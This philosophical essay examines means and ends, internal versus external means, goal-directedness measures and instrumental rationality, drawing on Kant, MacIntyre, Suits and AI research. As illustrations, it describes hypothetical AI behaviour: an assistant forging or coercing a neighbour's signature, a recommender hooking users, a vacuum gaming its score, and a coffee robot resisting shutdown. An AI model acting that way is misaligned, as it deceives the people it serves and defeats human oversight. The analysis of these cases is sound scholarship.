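# Means and Ends in Goal-Directed Agents: External and Internal Relations, and Whether Agents Must Be Modelled as Instrumentally Rational

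## What means, ends and goal-directed agents are

An end is what an agent acts for. It may be a state of the world such as a warm room, an activity such as playing a sonata, or a relationship such as a friendship. A means is what the agent does or uses for the sake of the end. Most means are causes of their ends, and one can describe the end without mentioning the means. Others seem to be part of the end itself. The difference matters when someone delegates a task.

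Suppose a homeowner wants to replace the fence she shares with her neighbour, and asks an assistant, human or software, to get the neighbour's agreement. The assistant can explain the plan, answer the neighbour's questions and hear him say yes. It can also threaten him until he signs, or forge his signature. Each method leaves the same signed form on file. Whether each also achieves what the homeowner asked for depends on what her end was, and on whether the means are part of that end.

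The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) lists some of the ways a means can serve an end. Flicking a switch causes a room to light up. Playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata. Registering for a conference meets a precondition of attending it, and vaccination prevents an illness that might have kept a pupil from finishing the school year. A means need only have a fair chance of working. People also use the word "end" loosely, both for an action (lighting the room) and for a state of affairs (the room's being lit).

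An agent is instrumentally rational when it takes suitable means to its ends, whatever they are. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant compares a physician who knows how to make his patient healthy with a poisoner who knows how to kill his victim. Kant considers the rules they follow equally good as rules of skill, because each serves its purpose perfectly. By the same standard, an assistant whose end is to have a signed form on file may be instrumentally rational in forging one.

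The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two things "rational" can mean in such a sentence. It can mean that an agent's attitudes are coherent, or that she has a reason to act as she does. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin is coherent when she reaches for the tonic, because her intention fits her desire and her belief. But on any theory that ties reasons to the facts, she has no reason to mix the drink.

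### Internal and external means

In *The Nature of the Virtues*, a 1981 essay drawn from his book *After Virtue*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre calls a means internal to an end when the end "cannot be adequately characterized independently of a characterization of the means". Otherwise the means is external. He needed the distinction to compare two views of virtue. On his reading of Aristotle, the exercise of the virtues is a component of the good life, so nobody could describe that life without mentioning the virtues. Benjamin Franklin also regarded the virtues as means to happiness, but he understood happiness as success, "prosperity in Philadelphia and ultimately in heaven", and one can describe prosperity without saying whether honesty or luck produced it. Aristotle never draws the distinction himself, as MacIntyre grants, but Aquinas does.

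Under this definition, a means is external to an end if one can fully describe the end without mentioning the means, and internal otherwise. A light switch is external to a lit room because describing the room as lit doesn't require saying how the light came on. This is true even if the switch is the only way to get light, because only the wiring makes it necessary. The measures of a sonata are internal to performing it, since a performance without them would not be a performance of that sonata. Conference registration is a harder case because it depends on what attending means. Registration is external if attending means sitting in the hall, which a gatecrasher can do, but internal if it means taking part as a delegate.

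The fence example works like the conference example. If the end is a signed form on file, a full description mentions a piece of paper, a signature and a filing cabinet, and explaining the plan, threatening the neighbour or forging his signature could each achieve it. But if the end is the neighbour's agreement, the description has to include him making up his mind about the plan and saying so, which forgery leaves out. The test therefore applies to an end under a description, and two people who disagree about whether a means is internal may simply have different ends in mind.

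Whether a means is internal to an end depends on what counts as describing the end "adequately". A description can always be lengthened, for example from a lit room to a room lit by the left-hand switch. If someone really wants the room lit by that switch, the switch is internal to the end. For everyone else, who would be just as content with another switch, the added detail is unnecessary. An observer cannot always tell which sort of person they are watching. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise this difficulty for artificial agents in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Winning a tennis match and winning it within a set number of minutes are different goals, and they argue that telling which one a system pursues is far from trivial unless someone has already defined the goals precisely.

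Internal relations come in two forms. With a required means, the end exists only if the agent reaches it in a certain way, as a pianist can play a sonata only by playing its measures. With an excluded means, the end does not exist if the agent tries to reach it in a certain way. On the view that a yes under threat is not an agreement, threatening the neighbour is an excluded means, while a letter, a telephone call and a chat all remain open. Either form can be restated as the other, since excluding threats is the same as requiring their absence. The distinction is still useful because an agent can avoid every excluded means without achieving the end. Suppose that a clerk mistakenly files the form with a signature that the neighbour wrote for some other purpose. Nobody threatened him or forged anything, so the assistant has used no excluded means, but there is no agreement because the neighbour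 never considered the plan.

"External" describes how a means is related to an end, not whether somebody imposed either on the agent. The homeowner gave the assistant its errand whether the errand was to get a form or to get an agreement. A person may choose for himself the end of being warm, to which his means are external, and may take over from a teacher the end of playing a sonata, to which the measures are internal. MacIntyre also applies "external" and "internal" to goods, as when he contrasts what only chess can give a child with the candy the child may win by playing. That contrast is between things worth having rather than between ways of getting them.

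### Willing an end, and fitting a model to an agent

The relation between an end and its means is different from the relation between willing the end and willing the means. Kant was describing the second when he held that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his control, so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions. He called this proposition analytic, meaning that it follows from the concepts alone, because to will something as one's own effect is already to think of oneself as its cause, and so as using means. This does not imply that every means is internal to its end.

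In Kant's own example, by contrast, the means is external to the end, although willing the end brings with it willing the means. To divide a line into two equal parts by a sure method, a geometer must draw two arcs from its endpoints. The arcs are external to the end because a halved line can be described completely without mentioning them. That they halve the line is a fact of geometry, which Kant counts as synthetic because reflecting on wanting the line halved would not reveal it. It is analytic, however, that a geometer who knows that nothing else will halve the line, and fully wills to halve it, also wills to draw the arcs. Readers disagree about whether Kant was describing what people who will an end in fact do or stating what reason requires of them. Christine Korsgaard's proposal that to will an end is to commit oneself to the means is one of several answers.

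A goal-directed agent is, roughly, a system that acts for an end. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) puts examples on a scale: a thermostat pursues a temperature, a chess engine pursues checkmate and plans many moves ahead, and a human being chooses goals, revises them and may pursue them for decades. He leaves open what exactly increases along the scale. *Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes that a system is trying to influence something only if it would act differently if its actions had different consequences. Levine's thermostat does not meet this criterion. If its output were connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it would still turn the device on whenever the room cooled, making the room even colder.

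MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead define goal-directedness in terms of prediction. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that one may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. On their definition, a system is goal-directed towards an objective to the extent that an observer predicts its behaviour well by supposing that it is optimising that objective. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to the left or to the right. An observer with no hypothesis gives each direction a probability of one half. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, an observer who models it as an imperfect pursuer of cheese predicts better, and the average logarithm of the probability given to its actual moves rises by 0.19. The gain is zero for a mouse that moves at random and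 0.69 for one that always goes towards the cheese, which is the maximum for a choice between two directions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident.

How much such a number reveals about the mouse is controversial. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that it indicates only the fit between a formal model and the system. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) attributes to Dennett's approach the rough claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether something is a goal-directed agent. Researchers who search the internal states of a neural network for goals assume, on the contrary, that there is something there to find. (Philosophers call Dennett's view instrumentalism, because it treats talk of goals as an instrument of prediction. This is a different use of the word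 from the one in "instrumental rationality".)

A model can predict an agent's behaviour well without settling how the agent's means relate to its end. If an assistant explains the fence to a neighbour, who then agrees to it, the assistant may be pursuing either a signed form or the neighbour's agreement, and its behaviour fits both hypotheses equally well. Even forging the signature would not show which goal it has, because it might care only about the form, or it might be pursuing agreement and falsely believe that the neighbour has authorised it to sign for him. As Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goals and models of the world.

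The choice of model can also build in an assumption about how means relate to ends. MacDermott and colleagues treat pursuing a goal as having a particular causal effect on the environment, a view they describe as common in philosophy but not universal. This description fits a mouse seeking cheese better than a pianist who pursues the goal of playing a sonata by playing it. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, an essay on how to make artificial agents safe, departs much further from this view. It describes a form of rational activity with no strict distinction between means and ends, in which a person who cares about honesty promotes it honestly.

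### States, histories and scores

Decision theorists and engineers share a small vocabulary for agents, and Levine sets out a current version. The state is how the world is at a given moment, including what is in the file and what the neighbour thinks of the fence. The agent usually cannot see all of this. It receives an observation, such as the neighbour's reply, and takes an action, such as sending him a drawing. The state then changes, and the cycle repeats. The history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. A trajectory is the complete record, including states the agent could not see. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks its next action given the history.

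A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, where an outcome is whatever the modeller has chosen to attach value to. An agent that maximises expected utility follows the policy with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Authors differ over what counts as an outcome. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) uses u(s), which scores each state *s* on its own, while Levine uses u(τ), which scores each whole trajectory *τ*.

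In the fence example, if the state covers only the contents of the file, u(s) gives explanation, threat and forgery the same score, while u(τ) can give 1 to the trajectory in which the neighbour listened and said yes and 0 to the other two. A fuller description of the state would also separate some of these cases, since the neighbour's fear is part of the world too. It is disputed whether a score on trajectories captures what it is for a means to be part of an end, or only adds a preference about means to an end that could be described without mentioning those means.

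A reward function is the rule that scores states, actions or histories when engineers train an artificial agent. In reinforcement learning, which Levine calls the dominant technique for training such agents, these scores shape the agent's behaviour. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* treats "reward function" and "utility function" as synonyms. Levine distinguishes them because an agent trained on a reward function often does not adopt that function as its own goal, especially when the conditions of use differ from those of training. Suppose that engineers give the assistant a point for each signed form, and that every neighbour in training is friendly and signs after a conversation. An assistant that has learned to seek forms will then earn the same points as one that has learned to seek agreement. Their behaviour can differ when a neighbour refuses, because the assistant that seeks agreement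 has to persuade him or report that he said no, while the assistant that seeks forms still has two ways of getting one.

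## Means as causes of an end described without them

On the external view, every means is only an efficient cause of its end. "Efficient cause" is Aristotle's term for the source of a change, such as the sculptor of a statue as opposed to the bronze. An agent chooses an action for what it brings about, and any other action with the same effects would do as well. For example, an assistant whose goal is a signed form has no reason to prefer explaining the fence to forging the signature, unless explaining is more likely to produce the form or takes less effort.

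The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright treated the means used in everyday action as causes of their ends. As van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci explain in *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (2022), he took acting to be interfering with the course of nature to bring something about or prevent it. In their example, someone who wants a parcel opened can rip the cardboard, cut the tape with a knife or use scissors. Each method is sufficient and none is necessary, so the person has to ask which serves the purpose best. Von Wright held that observation can answer this, because the connection between the instrument and the open parcel is causal. Van Berkel and his co-authors prefer to distinguish instruments from causes, since people learn from experience that knives open parcels without knowing the physics of cutting. The methods can be compared because "the parcel is open" describes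 the same result whichever one is used.

### Acts as functions from states to consequences

The statistician Leonard Savage gave this picture a mathematical form. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) defines the world as whatever the person is concerned about, and a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". A consequence is "anything that may happen to the person". An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. If *f* is an act and *s* a state, *f(s)* is what happens to someone who does *f* when the world is in state *s*.

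His example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The table below adds a fourth act, candling, or holding the egg up to a bright lamp to see whether it is good before using or discarding it. The utilities are invented.

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
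| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelet: 10 | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed: 0 |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 9 | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 7 |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed: 6 | Five-egg omelet: 8 |
| Candle first | Six-egg omelet: 10 | Five-egg omelet: 8 |

A six-egg omelet is worth 10 whether the cook took a chance or used the lamp, and a five-egg omelet is worth 8 whether he threw out the rotten egg without looking or looked first. Using the saucer lowers the value by a point only because the consequence includes washing it.

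The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all states, of *p(s)* × *u(f(s))*, where *p(s)* is the probability of state *s* and *u(f(s))* is the utility of the act's consequence in that state. If the egg is good with probability 0.8, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 8, breaking it into the saucer 8.6, throwing it away 6.4 and candling it 9.6. Without a lamp for candling, the cook should use the saucer, unless he thinks the probability that the egg is good is more than 7/8, in which case he should use the bowl.

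Savage remarks that if two acts had the same consequences in every state, there would be no point in considering them two different acts. If a cook could learn as much by floating an egg in water as by candling it, with no more trouble, floating and candling would be one act. *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2013) starts with actions, states and a function that gives a consequence for each pair of action and state, so that every action induces an act in Savage's sense. In this notation, floating and candling are two actions that induce the same act. Savage also treats a whole plan, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast in case of disaster, as a single decision, so its steps count only through their consequences.

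The cook's choices alone do not prove that he values omelets in this way. Savage's axioms guarantee that a probability function and a utility function of the kind above will fit his preferences, given a supply of constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. But *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli 2021) shows that the same preferences also fit infinitely many other representations, including some in which the probabilities and utilities both vary with the act and the two variations cancel out. Breaking the egg into the bowl is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. An observer could also get 8 by supposing that, for this act, the cook gives a good egg a probability of only 0.5 and values the resulting six-egg omelet at 16. The rule that a consequence keeps its value from row to row therefore comes from the standard way of representing preferences.

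Using the framework does not commit anyone to external ends either, because Savage allows a consequence to involve anything a person could be concerned about, including other people's well-being and the will of God. Ends become external when the modeller lists consequences without saying how they came about, as in most of the omelet table.

### The rational agent and the standard model

Artificial intelligence adopted the same structure. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The agent's actions take the environment through a sequence of states, and a performance measure scores that sequence. Whatever it has perceived so far, a rational agent selects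 an action expected to maximise the measure, given that evidence and its built-in knowledge.

Russell and Norvig give the example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If the designer scores it by the amount of dirt it collects, a rational cleaner can collect the dirt, dump it on the floor and collect it again. They therefore recommend rewarding a clean floor. More generally, they advise designers to base the performance measure on "what one actually wants in the environment" rather than on how they think the agent should behave. Drake University's *CS143*, an artificial intelligence course, teaches the same rule with the same example.

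Suppose that both squares are dirty and that the cleaner earns one point per clean square after each of 1,000 steps. It sucks, moves to the other square, sucks again, and ends with 1,998 points. Its score is the same whether it stands still for the remaining 997 steps or shuttles back and forth. If the designer deducts a point for each move, the cleaner that stands still gets 1,997 and the one that shuttles gets 1,000. A performance measure can therefore depend on what the agent does, and Russell and Norvig also mention penalties for electricity and noise. But a designer weighs these penalties against clean floors, and a floor is just as clean if the cleaner reached it by a wasteful route.

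Russell later criticised this approach, which he called the "standard model", in which people specify an objective and the machine optimises it. He expects it to become untenable in real applications because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and he proposes machines that are uncertain about the true objective and therefore defer to humans. Lecture slides from UC Davis present his two definitions together. A machine is intelligent to the extent that it acts in ways likely to achieve its own objectives, and beneficial to the extent that it acts in ways likely to achieve ours. The definitions differ only in whose objectives count, and under both, an action is good to the extent that it can be expected to achieve an objective. A machine of the kind Russell proposes might do better with the fence, since it could learn that the homeowner would be appalled by a forgery.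 It could record this either as a dislike of forgery or as part of what she means by agreement, and the definition of a beneficial machine allows either.

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, think Russell should have gone further. They call the standard model an extreme form of instrumentalism and deny that a machine is really intelligent if it efficiently serves pointless ends, even when humans want those ends. They think a machine should respond to reasons for adopting one end over another. This objection concerns which ends a machine should have. A machine could judge well which ends are worthwhile and still treat every means as a replaceable cause of them.

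### A causal test for what an agent intends

Some researchers have used the external picture to define intention, but they disagree about how. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that one well-known textbook calls the search for a formal definition "the road to hell". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a substitution test. An agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. She would not bother if they were going to grow anyway, so she intends their growth.

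Their recommender system shows how the test works. The system earns 1 if a user watches and 0 otherwise. Half the users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and each will watch either the preferred genre or addictive content. The system shows everyone addictive content, so everyone watches and it earns 1 on average. If it had shown everyone comedy, the drama lovers would not have watched and it would have averaged 0.5. But if the outcome were held fixed, so that everyone watched whatever the system showed, comedy for everyone would earn as much as addictive content, so by the test the system intended its users to watch.

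The same test identifies the means. Suppose, extending the original example slightly, that addictive content works by producing a craving, and that a user with the craving will watch anything. If the drama lovers had the craving regardless of what the system showed them, they would watch comedy too, and showing everyone comedy would again earn 1. So the system also intended the craving, which is an instrumental goal, meaning an outcome that an agent pursues as a means to something else. Suppose too that addictive content makes users lose sleep. If they were guaranteed to lose sleep anyway, the comedy policy would still earn only 0.5, so the lost sleep is an unintended side effect even if the system foresaw it. Similarly, Ward and colleagues conclude that a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money does not intend to destroy his neighbour's car, even though he knows the fire will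 destroy it.

Two refinements complete the definition. First, the test must hold a set of outcomes fixed together, because an agent may have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax, but she would not give for any one of these reasons alone. Second, the set must be the smallest that works. Otherwise the charity's newsletter, which she never wanted, would also count as intended.

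An agent may also intend an outcome only in some circumstances. Suppose the alternative to the system's actual policy is to show everyone comedy. Comedy lovers would watch anyway, so this alternative would be as good as the actual policy if drama lovers were guaranteed to watch too. Relative to this alternative, the system intentionally causes only the drama lovers to watch. If the alternative is instead to show everyone the wrong genre, the system intentionally causes both groups to watch. Whether it intends the comedy lovers to watch therefore depends on which alternatives the modeller includes.

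Formally, let π be the agent's policy and π′ an alternative from a chosen reference set. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes O in a given setting if there is a set of outcomes Y that includes O, and a set of settings W that includes the given one, such that

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with Y fixed in W at the values it has under π],

and no smaller Y or W would satisfy the inequality. (Strictly, each outcome in Y may have its own set of settings.)

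Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. In the recommender, the path runs from the content shown to the craving, then to watching, and then to the reward. Lost sleep is not on this path, so the recommender cannot intend it. Their example of a long path is a coffee-fetching robot. If the robot succeeds, it intended to acquire the beans, to operate the espresso machine and to resist anyone who tried to switch it off first. Resisting shutdown is a standard example of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different ends tend to seek the same means.

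The recommender also earns 1 under a helpful policy that shows each user their preferred genre. Nothing in the system's end distinguishes giving people what they like from getting them hooked.

The beliefs of real systems are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues apply the test by fixing an outcome in the environment and seeing whether the behaviour changes. They tested an agent that other researchers had trained in the video game CoinRun, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course.

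The intentions of language models are harder to infer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended him to learn how to make it. Ward and colleagues leave open whether this is right. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness.

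The test is reliable only if the observer and the agent share a causal model of the situation and the agent adapts nearly optimally when the situation changes. The first condition is doubtful for model-free agents, which learn which actions are rewarded without learning to predict their outcomes. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such agents can still intend outcomes, and suggests looking for something like disappointment in their value estimates. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) avoids the problem by applying the idea to designs, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture.

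### Reasons for treating means as causes

Guan argues for the external view in *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, reasoning that ends must be external to what an agent does because an agent able to adopt its end directly would not need to weigh actions. But this shows only that an agent must be able to fail to reach its end. A pianist can fail to play a sonata, and has to choose fingerings and a tempo, even though playing the measures is part of playing the sonata. The better reasons for the external view are practical.

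If several means lead to the same end, one can rank them. Suppose a list of 1,000 names must be put in alphabetical order. Insertion sort, which places each name among those already in order, may need 499,500 comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and merges them, always needs fewer than 10,000. Both produce the same list, so the ranking depends only on how much work each takes. In the fence example, the means can be ranked just as clearly if the end is a signed form. Explaining the plan yields a form only if the neighbour is willing, whereas forgery yields one in either case and takes less time. If the end is the neighbour's agreement, forgery doesn't achieve it at all. The assistant can then rank only methods that leave the neighbour to make up his own mind, such as a letter and a telephone call.

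The view also allows for solutions that nobody foresaw, which is a good reason for Russell and Norvig's rule about performance measures. If a designer asks a heating system for 20 degrees by seven in the morning, without requiring the boiler to start at six, the system may save gas by opening the blinds on sunny mornings. It might also do something she would hate, such as heating the room with an open oven. The room would still be warm, and she could count the gas bill and the risk of fire against that solution. A forged signature may be just as unforeseen, but the homeowner's objection would not be merely to drawbacks of this kind, because a forged signature does not produce the agreement the homeowner wanted.

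External ends are also easy to state before anyone knows how to reach them. A programmer can specify sorting in one line by requiring that the output contain the same items as the input, in order. She can then check the output of any algorithm, even one not yet invented, without looking at how it works. A thermometer likewise shows the room's temperature regardless of how it was reached. The homeowner can also ask for her neighbour's agreement before deciding whether to write or call. But she cannot tell whether he agreed by looking in the file, and she cannot say what she is asking for without saying something about how he comes to sign. The advantage is greatest for ends that are easy to state in full, and Russell objects to the standard model because many of the ends people care about are hard to state that way.

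Finally, explanations of behaviour need no relation other than cause and effect. The robot fetches beans because beans lead to coffee. One can test this by giving it beans and seeing whether it skips the errand. Similarly, a boiler heats a room by heating water, which heats the air. In the fence case, a conversation changes the neighbour's mind or a threat frightens him, and one could trace the effects of either as far as the movement of his pen. But a complete account of those causes would not settle whether a signature given out of fear is an agreement, because that depends on what an agreement is.

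The substitution test has the same difficulty. A modeller can easily suppose that users watch whatever the recommender shows them. But to suppose that forging the signature also caused the neighbour to agree, she would have to imagine that the forgery somehow led him to consider the plan and accept it. She can set the agreement variable to "yes" when the signature is forged, without modelling what he thinks, but then the variable no longer represents an agreement.

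## Ends that are partly defined by how they are reached

Performances, victories and friendships, like the neighbour's agreement, seem to be partly defined by how they come about. They are easily confused with ends that merely have one available cause, such as light in a room with a single switch.

### Parts of an end

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes making, which has an end other than itself, from doing, in which acting well is itself the end. A shipbuilder's work is finished when the ship is built, and a buyer can inspect the hull without knowing which tools shaped it. Someone whose end is to deal fairly with a customer achieves it in the dealing itself and makes no comparable product.

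Aristotle also distinguishes a *kinesis*, a movement towards a separate goal, from an *energeia*, an activity that contains its own end. In *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas), Hurka explains a grammatical test for telling them apart. Someone who has driven to Toronto is no longer driving there, whereas someone who has contemplated a problem may still be contemplating it. The test shows whether an activity has a finishing point, which is slightly different from whether its means are internal. A pianist who has played a sonata is no longer playing it, so the test classifies playing a sonata as a movement, even though playing its measures is part of playing the sonata.

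According to Aristotle, people deliberate about what is "towards" an end, not about the end itself. Translators often call this the "means", which suggests the external view, on which a doctor takes health as given and asks only what will produce it. J. L. Ackrill pointed out in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* (1974) that one thing can also be for the sake of another by being part of it. A golfer buys a club in order to play golf, but putting is part of playing golf, and playing golf may be part of a good holiday. David Wiggins argued in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975) that what is "towards" an end includes whatever would constitute it, so people also deliberate to find out what their ends consist in.

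Suppose a woman wants a good holiday and has no plans. She can ask how to get to the coast, which is a question about causes. She can also ask what a good holiday would be for her this year, and conclude that it would be a week of walking with her sister. The walking would then be what the holiday consists of, not a cause of it. It is part of the definition of her end, but only as she now conceives that end, since a good holiday in general does not require walking the way a particular sonata requires its measures.

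Scholars still disagree about whether Aristotle thought happiness includes many activities, as Ackrill held, or only contemplation, but the difference between being part of an end and causing it does not depend on the answer.

### Games

In *What Is a Game?* (1967), the philosopher Bernard Suits concludes that winning at poker means gaining money by the means that the rules permit. He bases this on cases in which a player goes home richer without having won, because another player repaid him a hundred dollars during the game or because he hit someone on the head and took his money. Golf has the same structure. Anyone who simply wanted a ball in a hole would carry it there, but a golfer wants to get it there in as few strokes as possible, and a stroke is a swing with a golf club, so carrying the ball is not a means to the golfer's end.

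Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, distinguishes three purposes a runner may truthfully give: to cross the finish line first, to win the race, or to take part in it. He calls the first a pre-lusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, "game", because one can describe it without mentioning the game. Winning is the lusory goal. A runner who cuts across the infield may cross the line first, but she has not won. Similarly, a boxer could keep his opponent down for a count of ten by shooting him, but he would not have won the match. The route is external to the goal of crossing the line first but internal to winning, because a competitor can win only by means that the rules allow.

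Games also have rules of skill, such as "Keep your eye on the ball", which are purely causal. A golfer who ignores this rule will probably play worse but will still be playing golf. The rule against carrying the ball is what Suits calls a constitutive rule, and anyone who breaks a constitutive rule is not playing the game at all. Suits notes that some rules carry a fixed penalty, and a hockey player may deliberately break one because the advantage is worth the penalty, and still win. So using a means that is against the rules does not always amount to failing to play the game.

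It is sometimes hard to describe the state a game aims at without referring to the game. For chess, Suits proposes a position in which the opponent's king is immobilised "in terms of the rules of chess". Describing that position requires the rules for how the pieces move but not an account of how the position arose, and a cheat could reach it by sliding a knight along a diagonal. In baseball, a runner scores by touching the bases in order, so the definition of a run includes the route. Diving is even less like golf, since nobody admires the resulting state of being underwater. Suits classed diving and figure skating as aesthetic performances and denied that they were games. Hurka (2015), in *On Judged Sports*, argues that they are both aesthetic performances and games, but the pre-lusory goal he finds in diving is itself an activity, to dive.

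One way to find out which end a person has is to offer the state without the activity. In *What Is a Game?*, Suits imagines someone in a labyrinth with paper walls when a friend appears overhead in a helicopter. If he wants to be outside, and has been following the passages only to avoid damaging the walls, he will accept a lift. If he wants to solve the labyrinth, he will refuse. Ward and colleagues' substitution test gives the same verdicts. Alice would stop watering her plants if they were going to grow anyway, but the solver has no reason to stop just because he could be outside without solving anything. (A refusal is not proof, of course. He may be afraid of heights.)

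The means to an end can also affect how much the end is worth without being part of what the end is. In *Games and the Good*, Hurka offers a model, which he calls artificial, of the value of achievement. Each goal that a person achieves has one unit of value, plus one for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Suppose a person achieves a goal by means of two others, each of which is achieved by means of two more. The top goal is worth 7 units, the middle ones 3 each and the lowest 1 each, making 17 in all, whereas seven unrelated achievements are worth 7. If the top goal is to stand on a summit, a climber might get 7 units for it and a helicopter passenger only 1, although both stand on the same summit. By contrast, a runner who cuts across the infield has not won the race, so she has no victory to value.

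### Practices

People often want to win for the sake of something further, and the whole game may then be an external means to it. MacIntyre imagines a seven-year-old who has no wish to learn chess. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing with him once a week, and the same again for winning, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. While candy is the child's only reason for playing, the child has no reason not to cheat, and every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. MacIntyre hopes the child will come to care about what chess itself offers, such as analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity. Once the child plays for those reasons, cheating will be self-defeating.

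Candy is external to chess because only the adult's promise connects the two. MacIntyre gives two reasons for calling the other goods internal. People can specify them only in terms of chess or a similar game, and only those who have played can recognise them. Only the first reason concerns what the goods are. He also says that they cannot be had in any other way, but that alone would not make them internal, any more than it does for the room with a single switch. If chess happened to be the only thing that calmed a restless child, the calm would still be an external good. The ability to see that giving up a rook will force checkmate in four moves is internal, because nobody can describe it without mentioning chess.

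It is less clear what a single act of cheating destroys. Suppose the child puts a captured rook back on the board while the adult is making tea. He has not won the game, and his advantage doesn't come from skill, but he keeps whatever skill he had acquired. MacIntyre grants that great chess players can be mean-spirited and great violinists vicious. He thinks such players depend on other people's virtues to keep the practice going, and deny themselves some of its goods.

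A practice, in MacIntyre's sense, is a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence and internal goods. Football is one, but throwing a ball skilfully is not. He thinks that practices need honesty, justice and courage, and he defines a virtue as a quality that "tends to enable" people to achieve those internal goods. That wording suggests a causal connection, and in some cases there is one. A chess player who listens honestly to criticism of her opening will probably improve, although she might have improved in some other way. But making only legal moves is part of what it is to win at chess.

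MacIntyre's comparison of Aristotle with Franklin shows the same difference across a whole life. Franklin advised that nothing was so likely to make a poor man's fortune as "probity and integrity". A man who is honest only for that reason is like the child who plays for candy, because he has no reason to be honest when lying would make him more money. Franklin could reply that such occasions are rare and hard to recognise, and he may have been right, but that would be a claim about what honesty usually causes. On MacIntyre's reading of Aristotle, a fortune made by lying is no part of a good life even if nobody finds out.

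### Ends that change as people pursue them

The American pragmatist John Dewey gave a different reason for not treating ends as fixed before the means are considered. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he retold Charles Lamb's story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burned down with pigs inside, its owners tasted the meat, and from then on people built houses, shut pigs inside and burned the houses down. Dewey argued that this is ridiculous only because people judge an end's value together with what it takes to reach it. He called the aims that guide action at a given moment "ends-in-view", and he expected people to revise them as they learned what the means required and what else those means produced.

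The homeowner might send the assistant to ask her neighbour about a fence, learn that he would prefer a hedge, and decide, after thinking about the price and the birds, that she would too. She chose the conversation as a means to her first end, and what she learned from it led her to adopt a new one. The dependence therefore runs both ways, but it is not definitional in either direction. A hedge along a boundary, for example, can be described without mentioning any conversation.

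This differs from the kind of deliberation that Wiggins described. The woman planning a holiday still wants a good holiday after deciding to go walking, and now knows what it will be, whereas the homeowner has stopped wanting a fence. It will not always be clear which has happened. If the homeowner had said at the start that she wanted "something nice along the boundary", choosing the hedge would have specified her original end.

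Both relations can hold in the same practice. According to MacIntyre, practices never have goals "fixed for all time". Medieval painters of saints treated a face as an icon and did not ask whether it resembled the saint. In the fifteenth century, some Flemish and German painters made likenesses of particular people, and Rembrandt later found a way to make a likeness that was also an icon. What painters had learned to do changed what they tried to do, much as Dewey would expect. Separately, the goods of portrait painting are internal to it because one cannot say what Rembrandt achieved without referring to painting.

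### When trying gets in the way

Some ends are hard to reach by aiming at them. In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster discusses mental and social states that can come about only as by-products of actions people take for other ends. His chapter *States that are essentially by-products* gives spontaneity as an example, and explains that trying to bring about such a state prevents it. Sleep is similar, in that a person who tries to fall asleep and keeps checking whether it is working may stay awake because of the effort.

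A doctor can recognise sleep from a person's breathing and brain activity without knowing whether it followed a warm bath, a pill or a dull book. Trying hard to fall asleep could look like an excluded means, because it gets in the way of sleep, but it is simply a bad way of causing it. With a different nervous system, people might fall asleep at will, and it would still be sleep. Even people as they are can bring it about deliberately by an indirect route, such as taking a sleeping pill.

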